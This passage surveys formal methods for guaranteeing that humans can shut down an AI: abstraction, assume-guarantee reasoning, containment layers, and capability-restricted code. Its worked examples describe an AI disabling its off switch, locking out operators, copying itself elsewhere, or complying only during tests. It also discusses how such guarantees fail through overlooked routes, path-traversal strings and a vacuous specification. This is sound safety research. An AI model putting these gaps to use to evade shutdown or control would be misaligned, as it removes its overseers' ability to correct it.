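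The program can't check the standing guarantee. It builds two ordinary models from the three-valued one, using one to prove a formula and the other to disprove it. In each model, an agent has either its may moves or its must moves, so the program accepts only formulas that give each agent a strategy once. The standing guarantee gives the humans strategies twice, first for everything they might do and then, at each step, for what they are able to do. The theory covers such formulas, but checking them would require changing the underlying model checker.

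In *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Kim (2023) let the user delete variables from each agent's description, then build the smaller model without first building the full one. They tested this on a postal voting system, checking that the number of votes counted never exceeds the number of ballot packages sent out. With six voters and two candidates, the largest set of deletions reduced the model from 34 million states to 207,000 and the checking time from 170 seconds to under two. The method can prove only that a property holds in every course of events, and they left strategic ability to future work.

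*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks and applies the method to a simplified model of Estonian voting, again without covering strategic ability. It notes that the may and must methods for strategic properties still have to generate the detailed model first, which isn't possible for an AI acting in the world.

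### Splitting states when the answer is unknown

When a formula comes out unknown, the modeller can split an abstract state into smaller groups and check again. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) describes an early version of this approach for ordinary temporal logic and reports a trial on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. With three truth values, a false answer is already reliable, so the procedure no longer has to check whether a counterexample is spurious, and only unknown answers need more work.

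In the earlier example where the humans can cut the power to either of two servers, merging the servers into one state made [H]off false in the over-approximation. With may and must moves, [H]off is unknown instead of false, because neither result of cutting the power to server 1 is certain. Splitting the merged state then makes [H]off true.

Splitting can also settle the question about the robot. [H]off is false in the state where the robot is plugged in and true in the state where it is unplugged. The operators then know that they should unplug it.

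Programs can choose the splits themselves. The 2022 framework of Belardinelli and colleagues looks for the "failure states" responsible for the unknown answer and refines the model there. *Agent-based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, presents a procedure that also generates new predicates for distinguishing states, and illustrates it on an auction with infinitely many states. Repeated splitting is not guaranteed to produce a definite answer. The 2022 framework deals with agents who can't see the whole state but remember everything they have seen, and no algorithm can settle every case for such agents.

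Splitting states also can't reveal a move that the detailed model lacks. An abstract state has a may move only if at least one detailed state in its group has a corresponding move. If the detailed model leaves out the robot, none of its abstractions contains "disable", even as a may move. [H]off then evaluates to true, and the procedure stops because it refines only unknown answers. Further splitting wouldn't change this, because refinement never changes a true answer.

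A modeller who suspects that a move is possible can add it as a may move without having a detailed model, and then settle the unknown answers by inspecting the real system. But this works only for moves that somebody has suspected or that the modeller has allowed for through havoc. Adding a newly discovered move is the reverse of refinement, because it gives the AI an extra may move, and it can turn a true answer into an unknown or false one.

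## The view that a guarantee should state what the AI is assumed not to do

A modeller who suspects that the AI could disable the switch can also state the assumption that it never will, and prove the guarantee under that assumption. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, one proves a property of one component under a stated assumption about the others, then justifies the assumption separately. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) traces the idea to work on program verification in the early 1970s, which researchers extended to temporal logic about a decade later.

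Every proof about an off switch already depends on conditions, because it assumes that the AI can make only the listed moves. On this view, the conditions should be stated next to the guarantee, where people can question them.

### The basic rule

In its simplest form, the rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI keeps the assumption A, whatever the humans do.
2. The humans have a strategy that achieves the goal G against every AI behaviour that keeps A.
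3. Therefore, the humans can achieve G against this AI.

The proof is short. Let the humans follow the strategy from the second premise. By the first premise A holds, so G holds too.

In the switch example with "disable", [H]off is false because pressing could lead to *locked*. If we assume that the AI never disables the switch, the second premise concerns only working and idling. Pressing leads to *off* in both cases, so the second premise is true. The calculation is the same as in the original model, which had no "disable". But the original model assumed the first premise implicitly by leaving out the "disable" column, whereas now somebody has to claim openly that the AI won't disable the switch.

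The first premise can also be a claim about what the AI chooses to do. If an AI can cut the wire but never would, it satisfies this assumption, even though the original model was wrong about what it can do. But the guarantee then depends on the AI's choices, rather than holding whatever the AI does.

An assumption that rules out only the move "disable" leaves eight of the nine responses, and several of them keep the AI running after a press. As with havoc, ruling out *locked* altogether isn't enough, but assuming that pressing always leads to *off* is enough. That assumption also covers moves that nobody has listed, because it describes an effect instead of a method. For example, an AI that melted the wire by overheating the equipment beside it would break the assumption even if nobody had thought of that method.

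### When two assumptions support each other

Suppose the AI promises to leave the switch alone as long as the operators leave its backups alone, and the operators promise to leave the backups alone as long as the AI leaves the switch alone. These promises don't show that either side will behave well. If both misbehave, neither promise's condition is met, so neither side has broken its promise.

The circular argument is sound if each side promises that something will never happen, and each side's conduct depends only on what the other has already done. More exactly, each side must keep its promise at the first step, and at every later step if the other has kept its promise at all earlier steps. Then there can't be a first step at which either side breaks its promise, so neither ever does.

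The argument fails if each side reacts to the other within the same step, since both sides could break their promises at once. It also fails for promises that something will eventually happen. If the AI will hand over its logs once the operators renew its licence, and the operators will renew it once they have the logs, both may wait forever.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a method by Chatterjee and Henzinger that deals with this by adding a requirement. Each of two components must meet its own specification whenever the other does, and the two must also meet both specifications when they run together. Engineers can then replace either component with any other that meets the same specification when run with the remaining one.

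### Splitting a coalition's goal

Mikulski and colleagues apply assume-guarantee reasoning to ATL with imperfect information, where agents see only part of the state. They describe each agent as a module that controls some variables and reads others. Two agents are neighbours if one reads a variable that the other controls.

Their first scheme splits the goal of a coalition C into local goals, one for each member. For each member i, the modeller also writes an assumption, which is a small automaton describing how the agents around i might behave. There are again two premises:

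- each member i, acting alone, has a strategy for its local goal in the system that consists of i and its assumption;
- the other agents within k links of i satisfy that assumption.

The conclusion is that C has a joint strategy that achieves all the local goals at once in the full system. By the second premise, every run of the nearby agents matches some run that the assumption allows, if we ignore irrelevant variables and repeated states. The assumption therefore over-approximates the agents around i, so a strategy that works against the assumption also works against those agents.

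Because the agents run on separate clocks, the scheme leaves out the "next step" operator. It therefore can't express [H]off, but it can express that the humans are able to turn the AI off eventually.

The scheme is sound but can't prove everything that is true. For example, suppose two trains share a tunnel, and a controller's signal lets in one at a time. Together, the trains can ensure that each uses the tunnel infinitely often by taking turns. Neither can ensure this alone, because the other train might keep the tunnel to itself, so the goal can't be split between them. A second scheme therefore allows groups of members of the coalition to have joint strategies. It can prove any true claim of this kind, but only because the modeller may put the whole coalition in one group, which can amount to checking the full model again.

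If the agents remember everything they have seen, model checking for coalitions with imperfect information is undecidable. The first scheme can still help in this case, because checking each member separately is decidable.

### The voting benchmark

*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) uses an election with a coercer as its test case. Each voter votes for candidate 1 or 2, decides whether to show the coercer the vote, and waits to find out whether the coercer will punish them. The test is whether the first voter can ensure that the coercer never punishes her unless she has voted for candidate 1. She can do this by voting for candidate 1, so the benchmark tests verification speed rather than the voting system.

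The assumption replaced the coercer with a simpler one who waits only for the first voter's report. The times in the table are for an approximate checking method with a two-hour limit.

| Voters | Whole model: states | Whole model: transitions | Whole model: time | With the assumption: states | With the assumption: transitions | With the assumption: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 2,216 | under 0.1 s | 161 | 528 | under 0.1 s |
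| 3 | 12,200 | 128,000 | 0.8 s | 1,127 | 7,830 | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | 279,000 | 6.7 million | 30 s | 7,889 | 108,000 | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 342 million | over 2 hours | 55,200 | 1.45 million | 8 s |
| 6 | – | – | over 2 hours | 386,000 | 19.2 million | 135 s |
| 7 | – | – | over 2 hours | – | – | over 2 hours |

Each extra voter multiplies the number of states by 23 in the whole model and by 7 in the reduced one, so the assumption only slows the growth. A direct search for a strategy took less than 0.1 seconds with either model whenever it finished, so the time saved, unlike the reduction in size, depends on the method.

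The benchmark also avoids the difficult step of splitting a goal among a coalition's members. Its coalition had only one member, as Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga (2022) note in *STV+AGR*, which describes their software. In a test in the 2023 paper that did involve splitting, factory robots had to keep their batteries from running out until at least one of them had delivered a package. The researchers guessed that the first robot could deliver a package by itself, which left the others with only their batteries to manage. In one configuration with three robots, the whole model had about 550,000 states and the search ran out of time. The split version had about 27,000 states, and the search took less than 0.01 seconds.

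The software can also generate assumptions automatically by combining the modules near an agent and removing the details that the agent can't observe. In later work on the same tool, *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) applies local abstractions and other methods to models of bridge, drone teams and smart factories.

But all these methods start from a full description of every agent. The coercer has two possible actions per voter, so a program can check that the simplified coercer allows for everything the real one might do. Nobody can write such a description for a capable AI, so the premise that the AI satisfies the assumption needs some other support.

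### Satisfying a guarantee by breaking its assumption

The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(A → G) combines the assumption A and the goal G. It means that the humans have a strategy which ensures that if A holds, G does too. But the formula is also true if they have a strategy that makes A false, whether or not G holds.

Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player on the team gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

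The technical example is a system that must grant every request in the next step, on the assumption that requests keep coming forever and nobody repeats a request before the system has granted it. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification because it makes the assumption impossible to meet. After the first request, either someone makes another before the first is granted or requests stop coming, and both break the assumption.

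The same can happen with the off switch. Suppose that whenever somebody opens the AI's cabinet, its software disables the switch as a precaution. The humans can then satisfy "if the AI never disables the switch, it eventually goes off" by opening the cabinet. Sensible operators wouldn't do this, but a program that searches for any strategy satisfying the formula might suggest it.

The alternative is to consider only AI strategies that keep A against every human strategy, and to require G against all of those. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) compares this with the implication for planning, the search for a course of action that reaches a goal, and synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from a specification. A human strategy that satisfies the implication also works under the alternative, because an AI strategy that keeps A against every human strategy keeps it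 against that one too. The reverse can fail, because the implication also requires G against AI strategies that keep A against that human strategy but not against every other.

The paper calls the implication too pessimistic, because the environment doesn't know which strategy the agent has chosen. That reason is weaker when the AI may be able to predict its operators. But the difference doesn't affect whether a solution exists. The paper shows that if some strategy achieves the goal under the assumption, then some strategy, perhaps a different one, enforces the implication.

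The alternative can also be vacuous. If the humans can force the AI to disable the switch, no AI strategy keeps the assumption A against every human strategy, so the guarantee holds trivially. We therefore need to know separately that the AI can keep A whatever the humans do, written ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩A in ATL. Bloem and colleagues report a similar condition from earlier work and consider it rather strong. For example, if the operators could ask a million questions at once, it excludes the assumption that the AI answers every question within a minute.

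### Doing better than the implication

Even a strategy that doesn't sabotage its assumption may stop working toward its goal once the assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When too many arrive, the assumption is false and the implication is true whatever the system does, so the system may stop serving any plane at all. An emergency program for an AI could have the same fault. If the AI disabled the main switch, the program might not try a second switch that still worked.

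Bloem and colleagues therefore want a system to do more than meet its guarantee while the assumption holds. It should also do as well as it can when the assumption fails, keep trying when it can't be sure of success, and help the environment to keep the assumption. They compare 11 approaches and find that none achieves all of this. Several would be useful for an off switch:

- *Strict implication* requires a system to avoid forbidden outcomes at least until the environment first does something forbidden. It rules out the system that never grants a request, but not if the guarantee is only that the system will grant each request eventually.
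- *Resilient systems* still meet their guarantee if the environment breaks the assumption up to k times between sufficiently long periods of good behaviour.
- *Best-effort strategies* are those that no other strategy beats, where one strategy beats another if it succeeds whenever the other does and in at least one further case. An emergency program with such a strategy would try the second switch if that could help and couldn't do harm.
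- *Fallback to a human* means that the system calls an operator some steps before it might fail. This works for an autopilot, but not if the AI has already locked the operators out.

### The weakest assumption that is enough

A guarantee is more useful if it assumes less, so one might look for the weakest assumption that makes the goal achievable. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, study how to compute one from the specification alone. They require that the system can't make the assumption false, since it could then satisfy the guarantee without achieving the goal.

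One of their examples comes from a hardware project. A system has to grant every request eventually, but must not grant anything in the step after a cancellation or another grant. It can't guarantee this if the environment keeps cancelling. Assuming that nobody ever cancels would be enough, but a system built on that assumption could ignore the cancel signal. It is also enough to assume that after every request, at least one later step has no cancellation.

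There may be no single weakest assumption. In the earlier example with two power lines, the humans can enforce *off* if they assume that the AI uses line 1, or if they assume that it uses line 2. Assuming only that it uses one or the other doesn't help, because they don't know which line to cut. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the system would have to know which of two signals the environment will eventually send.

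Their algorithm works on turn-based games and has two steps. It first finds all the states from which the two sides could reach the goal if they cooperated, and rules out the environment moves that leave this set. Suppose that the humans choose whether to press or wait, the AI then chooses among *run*, *off* and *locked*, and the goal is to reach *off* eventually. By cooperating, the two sides can reach the goal from every state except *locked*, so the algorithm rules out exactly the AI moves that lead there. This gives the assumption "the AI never disables the switch" without using any information about the AI.

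This isn't enough, because the AI could ignore the button forever. The second step adds a fairness assumption, which here could be that the AI doesn't stay on if the humans keep pressing the button forever. An equally minimal assumption would be that the AI eventually switches itself off if the humans wait forever. Both make the goal achievable, and we could decide which to believe only by knowing more about the AI.

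The first step takes polynomial time. Finding the smallest set of fairness assumptions is NP-hard, so Chatterjee and colleagues instead find a set from which no assumption can be removed.

### Guarantees that degrade gradually

An ordinary guarantee gives no protection once its assumption fails, even if the breach is tiny. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, changed the meaning of "if" so that a small breach of the assumption may cause only a small breach of the guarantee. Murano, Neider and Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, extended this to ATL. A claim that something always holds now has one of five truth values:

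| Truth value | When "the switch works" is true |
|---|---|
| 1111 | at every step |
| 0111 | at all but finitely many steps |
| 0011 | at infinitely many steps, but also false at infinitely many |
| 0001 | at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | never |

An "if" sentence is fully true when the value of the guarantee is at least as high as that of the assumption. Otherwise it has the value of the guarantee. The value of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ψ is the highest value of ψ that the humans can enforce.

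Consider the sentence "if the AI never cuts the wire, the switch always works", where the first half is the assumption and the second half is the guarantee. If the AI cuts the wire in a single step, the assumption has the value 0111. If nobody can repair the switch, it works for a while and then never again, so the guarantee and the whole "if" sentence both drop to 0001. If the humans can always repair it within a few steps, the guarantee also has the value 0111 and the "if" sentence is fully true. The truth values therefore distinguish a system that can tolerate this small breach from one where it is disastrous.

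Murano and colleagues show that checking formulas of the robust logic is no harder, in complexity class, than checking ATL formulas. The formula here puts the assumption and the guarantee under a single strategy, so it belongs to a richer version of the logic. Checking formulas of that version is much harder, but its complexity class is still no higher than it would be without robustness.

The five values are too coarse to distinguish a switch that is broken for one step from one that is broken for a million steps and then works for ever. Bloem and colleagues describe other methods that count the steps at which the assumption and the guarantee fail and try to keep the ratio small. But these methods can't count failures of a claim that something will eventually happen, because it might always happen later. Counting also suits interruptions better than irreversible harm. An AI that needs only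 one step to copy itself elsewhere breaks the assumption briefly, but the humans can't undo the result.

### Grounds for an assumption about a capable AI

Somebody still has to show that the AI satisfies the assumption. Bloem and colleagues rank the parts of a system by how much they trust them. Parts that a program derives from a specification are correct by construction. Parts that people write can be presumed correct, but not with certainty. Assumptions about human operators, or about parts that interact with the physical world, deserve scepticism. A trained AI is neither derived from a specification nor written by hand, so it has no obvious place in this ranking.

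*Training* can make the AI less inclined to break the assumption, which is a reason to expect good behaviour in situations like those in training. But training doesn't remove any of the AI's moves, and the training process alone doesn't prove that the AI will never disable the switch in a new situation.

A single breach in testing disproves the assumption, but testing can't prove that the AI will never break it. If 1,000 independent tests produce no breach, we can be 95 per cent confident that the AI breaks the assumption in less than about 0.3 per cent of such situations, which still allows up to 3,000 breaches in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the AI behaves the same way in both, but an AI that recognises tests might keep to the assumption only during them.

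*Physical enforcement* can support the claim that the AI is unable to break the assumption. For example, if the button pulls out a plug that the AI can't reach, the guarantee still holds "whatever the AI does", which training and testing can't achieve. But the inspection has to be right, and its findings have to stay true as parts wear out and people rearrange cables. The inspection also has to cover every route by which the AI can affect the outside world (a condition called effect exclusivity).

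Weaker grounds for assuming A can still support a claim about probability. If the humans can achieve G whenever A holds, and A fails with a probability of at most 0.3 per cent, their strategy fails with at most that probability. When a proof uses several assumptions, their failure probabilities may add up, so with ten such assumptions the strategy could fail with a probability of up to 3 per cent.

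### Does naming the assumption solve anything?

One can object that this approach only restates the problem, because it replaces the question of whether the AI can disable the switch with the question of whether the assumption is true. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues supports this objection. It derives the assumption from the goal, so the assumption can't be evidence that the goal will be achieved.

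Such an assumption is also hard to word, because one that names particular moves leaves out those nobody has thought of, and one broad enough to cover those too may be almost the same claim as [H]off.

The reply is that people can check a named assumption, monitor it while the AI is running, and make somebody responsible for it, but they can't do any of this with an omission. "Pressing always leads to *off*" might rest on the narrower assumptions that the AI can't reach the cable, that it has no second source of power, and that it can't persuade the operators to reconnect it. An electrician can take responsibility for the first two. The managers know that the third is the weak point, and could require two people to approve any reconnection.

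This answers the objection when the narrower assumptions are easier to establish than the original goal and together imply it. Proving that implication is then useful. If the only available assumption restates the goal, the objection still holds.

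## The view that the AI's interface should make the list of moves true

Of the grounds discussed for trusting an assumption about the AI, only physical enforcement lets a guarantee hold whatever the AI does. Some researchers want to extend this enforcement from the off switch to everything the AI does. They would build the channel through which the AI acts so that it can make only the listed moves, rather than try to describe every move it might have.

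In the switch example, suppose the AI can only pass one of two values, "work" or "idle", to separate software that carries out the request. The original two-column table is now correct because engineers built the system to match it. The AI may have worked out how to cut the wire behind the switch, but it has no way to request that. Instead of predicting the AI, the engineers have to check ordinary software, which is hard but something people know how to do.

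### An AI with no description

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this idea to agentic frameworks, the software that passes a language model's output to tools such as file readers. They call the framework a *containment layer* and compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when operators lose control, whatever the cause.

They write their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker for proofs about code. The AI appears in it as a procedure with no body. Its declaration states only that it returns a value of a certain type, which lists the kinds of request that the layer accepts, with details such as a file path. Dafny has no other information about the procedure, so it accepts the proof only if the layer is safe for every value of that type. This is havoc over a list of moves that the interface fixes. (Moon and Varshney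 call these values typed actions.)

The list can include requests that the AI shouldn't make. If the AI asks to read a file outside its own folder, the layer refuses, and the model represents this as an event with no effect. The guarantee covers how the layer handles each request, so it holds however often the AI asks.

The method covers only what Moon and Varshney call boundary-enforceable properties, which depend only on the state, the AI's move, the resulting event and the next state. "The AI reads only files in its own folder" is one of these, but "The AI tells the truth" isn't, because it depends on what the output means.

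An off switch can fit this pattern. Suppose that before carrying out each request, the layer checks whether somebody has pressed the button. Then "After a press, the layer carries out no requests" is boundary-enforceable, and a proof of it would cover every AI that acts through the layer. But *off* would mean only that the AI can't act through the layer, and its program might still be running.

### The soundness theorem

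The theorem relates two systems with the same set of AI moves. One is a simple abstract model and the other is a detailed description of the containment layer. In both, a step starts from a state s, takes a move a from the AI, and produces an event e and a next state s′. A safety policy Π(s, a, e, s′) fixes which steps are acceptable. The abstract model has a policy Π<sub>M</sub> and the layer has a policy Π<sub>I</sub>. There are two premises:

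- *Abstract safety.* Whatever moves the AI makes, every step of the abstract model satisfies Π<sub>M</sub>.
- *Refinement.* The two starting states match. Whenever two states match and the layer can take a step with move a, the abstract model can take a step with the same move, a matching event and a matching next state. If the abstract step satisfies Π<sub>M</sub>, the layer's step satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>.

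The conclusion is that every step of the layer satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>, whichever AI is choosing the moves.

To prove this, take any AI and any run it produces in the layer. The starting states match, so refinement gives an abstract step that matches the layer's first step. The states after that step match too, so the same argument applies to every later step. This builds a run of the abstract model out of the AI's moves. By abstract safety, every step of that run satisfies Π<sub>M</sub>, and by refinement every step of the layer's run satisfies Π<sub>I</sub>.

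The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses, so the AI may remember everything, plan far ahead and know all of the layer's code. Refinement is close to an alternating simulation for the empty coalition, because it matches every step that the layer can take, whoever causes it.

### Effect exclusivity

The theorem is about a description of the layer. To apply it to a deployed AI, Moon and Varshney need a further condition, *effect exclusivity*, which requires that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the layer's interface and corresponds to an event in the model. If the AI's program has its own network connection, the condition is false. The theorem is still correct, but the guarantee about the deployed system is vacuous, just as it was when the AI had the unlisted move "disable".

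The interface changes the question of whether the list is complete from one about everything the AI might think of to one about the routes out of a machine. This is progress, because engineers can trace cables, network connections and file permissions. But they still have to show that no other route exists, and if they overlook one, the list is incomplete.

People also have to trust several other things:

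- the policy Π<sub>I</sub>, which may not capture what its authors wanted;
- the rules for matching the states and events of the two systems;
- Dafny's checker, and the compiler that turns the verified code into Python;
- the code that turns the language model's text into one of the listed moves.

The code that interprets the AI's text is small, but a mistake in it could be serious. If the code ran the text as a program, the AI could act before the verified part of the software had started.

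Moon and Varshney don't have to trust the AI, its training or its instructions. They point out that Dafny rejects a failed refinement proof, so the failure is easy to notice. An overlooked route or a badly chosen policy produces no such warning.

### The test on PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program, or workflow, is a graph of steps, and the output of each step determines which one comes next. The interface they verified has four kinds of move. Their policy allows the AI only to read files inside a workspace folder, call tools on an approved list, and take up to a fixed number of steps.

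Formal specifications usually take a lot of expert work, so two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that can see the code might simply define safe behaviour as whatever the code does. The code was therefore hidden from the model while it wrote the safety conditions, and the results were compared with a version in which it could see the code.

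Each specification went on to the final check only if Dafny could read it, rejected a copy with most of the proof removed, and rejected another copy with a deliberate mistake in the proof.

They made four runs on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. The language models used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (pieces of text) per run, and 25 to 56 per cent more when they had access to the code. The researchers also gave the compiled Python program both permitted and forbidden requests, and it recorded only permitted events.

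This is a small test. Moon and Varshney name larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds of move, as the next step.

### A safety condition about an empty list

One of the accepted specifications was useless as a safety check. The document workflow kept a list of the documents the AI had read, and each had to be on an approved list. But the template that the researchers gave the language model had no place for documents, only for a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools.

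When the model couldn't see the code, it used the list of tool calls to represent documents. The condition "every tool call is approved" then meant that every document was approved, which was confusingly worded but was what the workflow needed. When the model could see the code, it didn't count documents as tools and left the list empty throughout. The condition was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing in the specification restricted which documents the AI could read.

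Both versions passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted both. The tests changed only the proof, in a part that didn't depend on whether the list was ever filled. Moon and Varshney propose another test to check that each safety condition applies to at least one thing that can occur.

This guarantee was vacuous because the model contained nothing for the condition to apply to, whereas the earlier one became vacuous because the world didn't match the model. Any competent reader may have been able to spot the empty list in a specification this short. But people use language models to produce more specifications than they would write by hand, and someone would have to read them all to catch such errors.

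### What a permitted tool does

A policy that checks only a tool's name doesn't limit what the tool does. Metere addresses this problem in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) for *skills*, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, such as reading files or contacting other computers. Metere aims to prove that the skill never uses any others.

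Like Moon and Varshney, Metere assumes that the AI may request anything, and he uses a programming language's types to block any request that needs an undeclared permission. The scripts, by contrast, are ordinary programs, so an analyser can over-approximate their effects without running them. A further check searches for short sessions in which something in the world changes without a matching entry in the log of approved requests.

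In his example, a skill fetches a web page and summarises it. Its declaration lists two actions, contacting certain websites and reading files in a cache folder. The analyser finds that the skill's script also writes to that folder. This is harmless, but the declaration was wrong, so somebody has to correct either the declaration or the script.

The theorems require an analyser that never misses an effect, but by default the published software searches the scripts for suspicious patterns of text. A search for the name of a dangerous function could miss a script that assembles the name from two halves. The search through sessions is also limited. Metere considers it practical to try every session with up to ten permissions and eight requests, which gives about 210 million cases, but he puts the usual number of requests between run-time checks at about 100. With only three permissions, there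 are 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, sessions of that length. The example assumes a more powerful solver, which the default software doesn't include.

His main definition also contains a slip. It requires the skill to have declared every permission that appears in a session, even in requests that the software refuses. No interface can stop an AI from requesting an undeclared permission, so the methods can at best show that no such request is granted.

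### A command line as one of the moves

One can learn little about what the AI can do from a short list of approved tools if one of them is a command line, as with the coding agents described earlier. Dafny would still verify the policy "the AI calls only approved tools" as quickly as before. But Moon and Varshney concede that a general command line "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the guarantee can't be stronger than what one knows about the command line.

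Inspecting each command before running it works for simple commands, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether running it would delete a file. A checker therefore has to reject some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through. Metere chooses to risk rejecting harmless ones. His analysis assumes that a script can have any effect if it can run text as code, or if it starts another program that the analysis hasn't covered.

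Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a less drastic answer in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. They let the AI write general programs, but only in a restricted form of Scala 3. A program can affect the outside world only by using a *capability*, a value that carries a permission, such as access to a particular folder. The compiler tracks which capabilities each part of a program can use. If a program breaks the rules, the compiler rejects it before it runs.

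One of their examples is an AI that must compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The contracts arrive in a sealed container. The AI can apply a function to the contents only if the function is *pure*, which means it computes a result and does nothing else. The result stays in the container. If the AI writes a function that also saves the text to an ordinary file, the compiler rejects it. This works even if the AI is cooperating with an attacker, because the compiler checks the program without relying on the AI that wrote it.

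The AI in this design has infinitely many moves, one for each program that the compiler accepts. A short set of rules defines them all, as with the Dolev–Yao attacker. Odersky and colleagues report that AI agents could write such programs with no significant loss in performance on their tasks.

Their design has its own version of effect exclusivity, which they call capability completeness. Capabilities must control every effect that matters for safety, apart from those that the system can contain while the program runs. For example, a program might leak a secret through the error message it produces when it crashes, so the system turns crashes into ordinary values that it can seal up. If somebody grants the AI a capability to start any program on the computer, the AI again has something like the command line, because those programs needn't follow the rules of Scala.

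| | What the AI hands over | What the check covers | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | one of a few kinds of request | how the layer responds to every request | the policy, the Dafny tools, no other route out |
| Metere | requests that may start scripts | the permissions that requests and scripts use | the analyser and the software that runs the skill |
| Odersky and colleagues | a program in restricted Scala | the capabilities that the program can use | the compiler, the library of capabilities, the software that runs the program |

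### Outputs can be counted, but their effects are open-ended

If moves are outputs, all of a language model's moves are easy to list. Each output is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, so one can list the strings by length, and alphabetically within each length, and every string will appear in the list. If the alphabet has 100 symbols and each output is limited to 1,000 symbols, the list is finite, with about 10<sup>2000</sup> entries.

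The hard part is the transition function, as it was for the agent that wrote programs for a robot arm, because a string's effect depends on what receives it. The same string deletes a folder if sent to a command line but is merely printed if sent to a printer. A sentence may have a large effect on an operator, but only if the operator reads it. The claim that an AI's options can't be listed is therefore plausible only if it is about the effects of the AI's outputs, since the outputs themselves can be listed.

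This gap can appear even in a simple rule. Moon and Varshney prove that, in PocketFlow, every recorded file path starts with the name of the workspace folder. If the rule only compares text, "/workspace/../secrets" passes. But the two dots mean "go up one level", so the file is outside the workspace. The output then satisfies the policy even though its effect violates it, unless another part of the software works out the real location first.

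### A world model for the effects

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed to deal with effects directly. Its approach combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically what would happen if the AI gave a certain output; a safety specification, which defines which results are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the model.

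They argue that a world model lets us verify claims about outcomes, and that without one we can verify only claims about how inputs relate to outputs. Containment verification uses no world model, which is why it can be so precise. It can prove that the AI reads only permitted files, but not that nobody comes to harm because of what the AI learned from them.

The world model supplies the transition function. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to over-approximate these effects where feasible. They rank ways of building a world model on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 the model is a learned simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 3 human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4 it has a proof that it follows soundly from the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible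 world. This is similar to applying havoc to the world as well as to the AI.

They doubt that anybody could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This is sound, but if the guard's set includes reconnecting the cable, the humans can't guarantee that the AI stays off.

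Critics might object that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If this chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model has a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> of being safe in reality over n steps. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 37 per cent, so the model must be very good or the plan must be short. It is also hard to know ε if the AI might look for situations where the model fails.

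They also argue that an AI which could carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so good enough models must be possible. I find this less convincing. An AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every output it approves. The AI's own model might also be impossible for humans to audit.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

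### What became of the programme

Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The original plan was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme turned to building a wider set of verification tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between, for example, parts of a power grid. This is a more modest target than a model of the world,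 since a firewall's specification can mostly describe which messages it lets through.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She also expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and the assumptions around them, which is also where the PocketFlow test went wrong.

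### Faults below the interface

The verified layer runs on other software, which runs on hardware. Moon and Varshney's model leaves out timing, side channels, hardware faults and the effects of several processes running at once. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that could give an ordinary program much greater powers. It went unnoticed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

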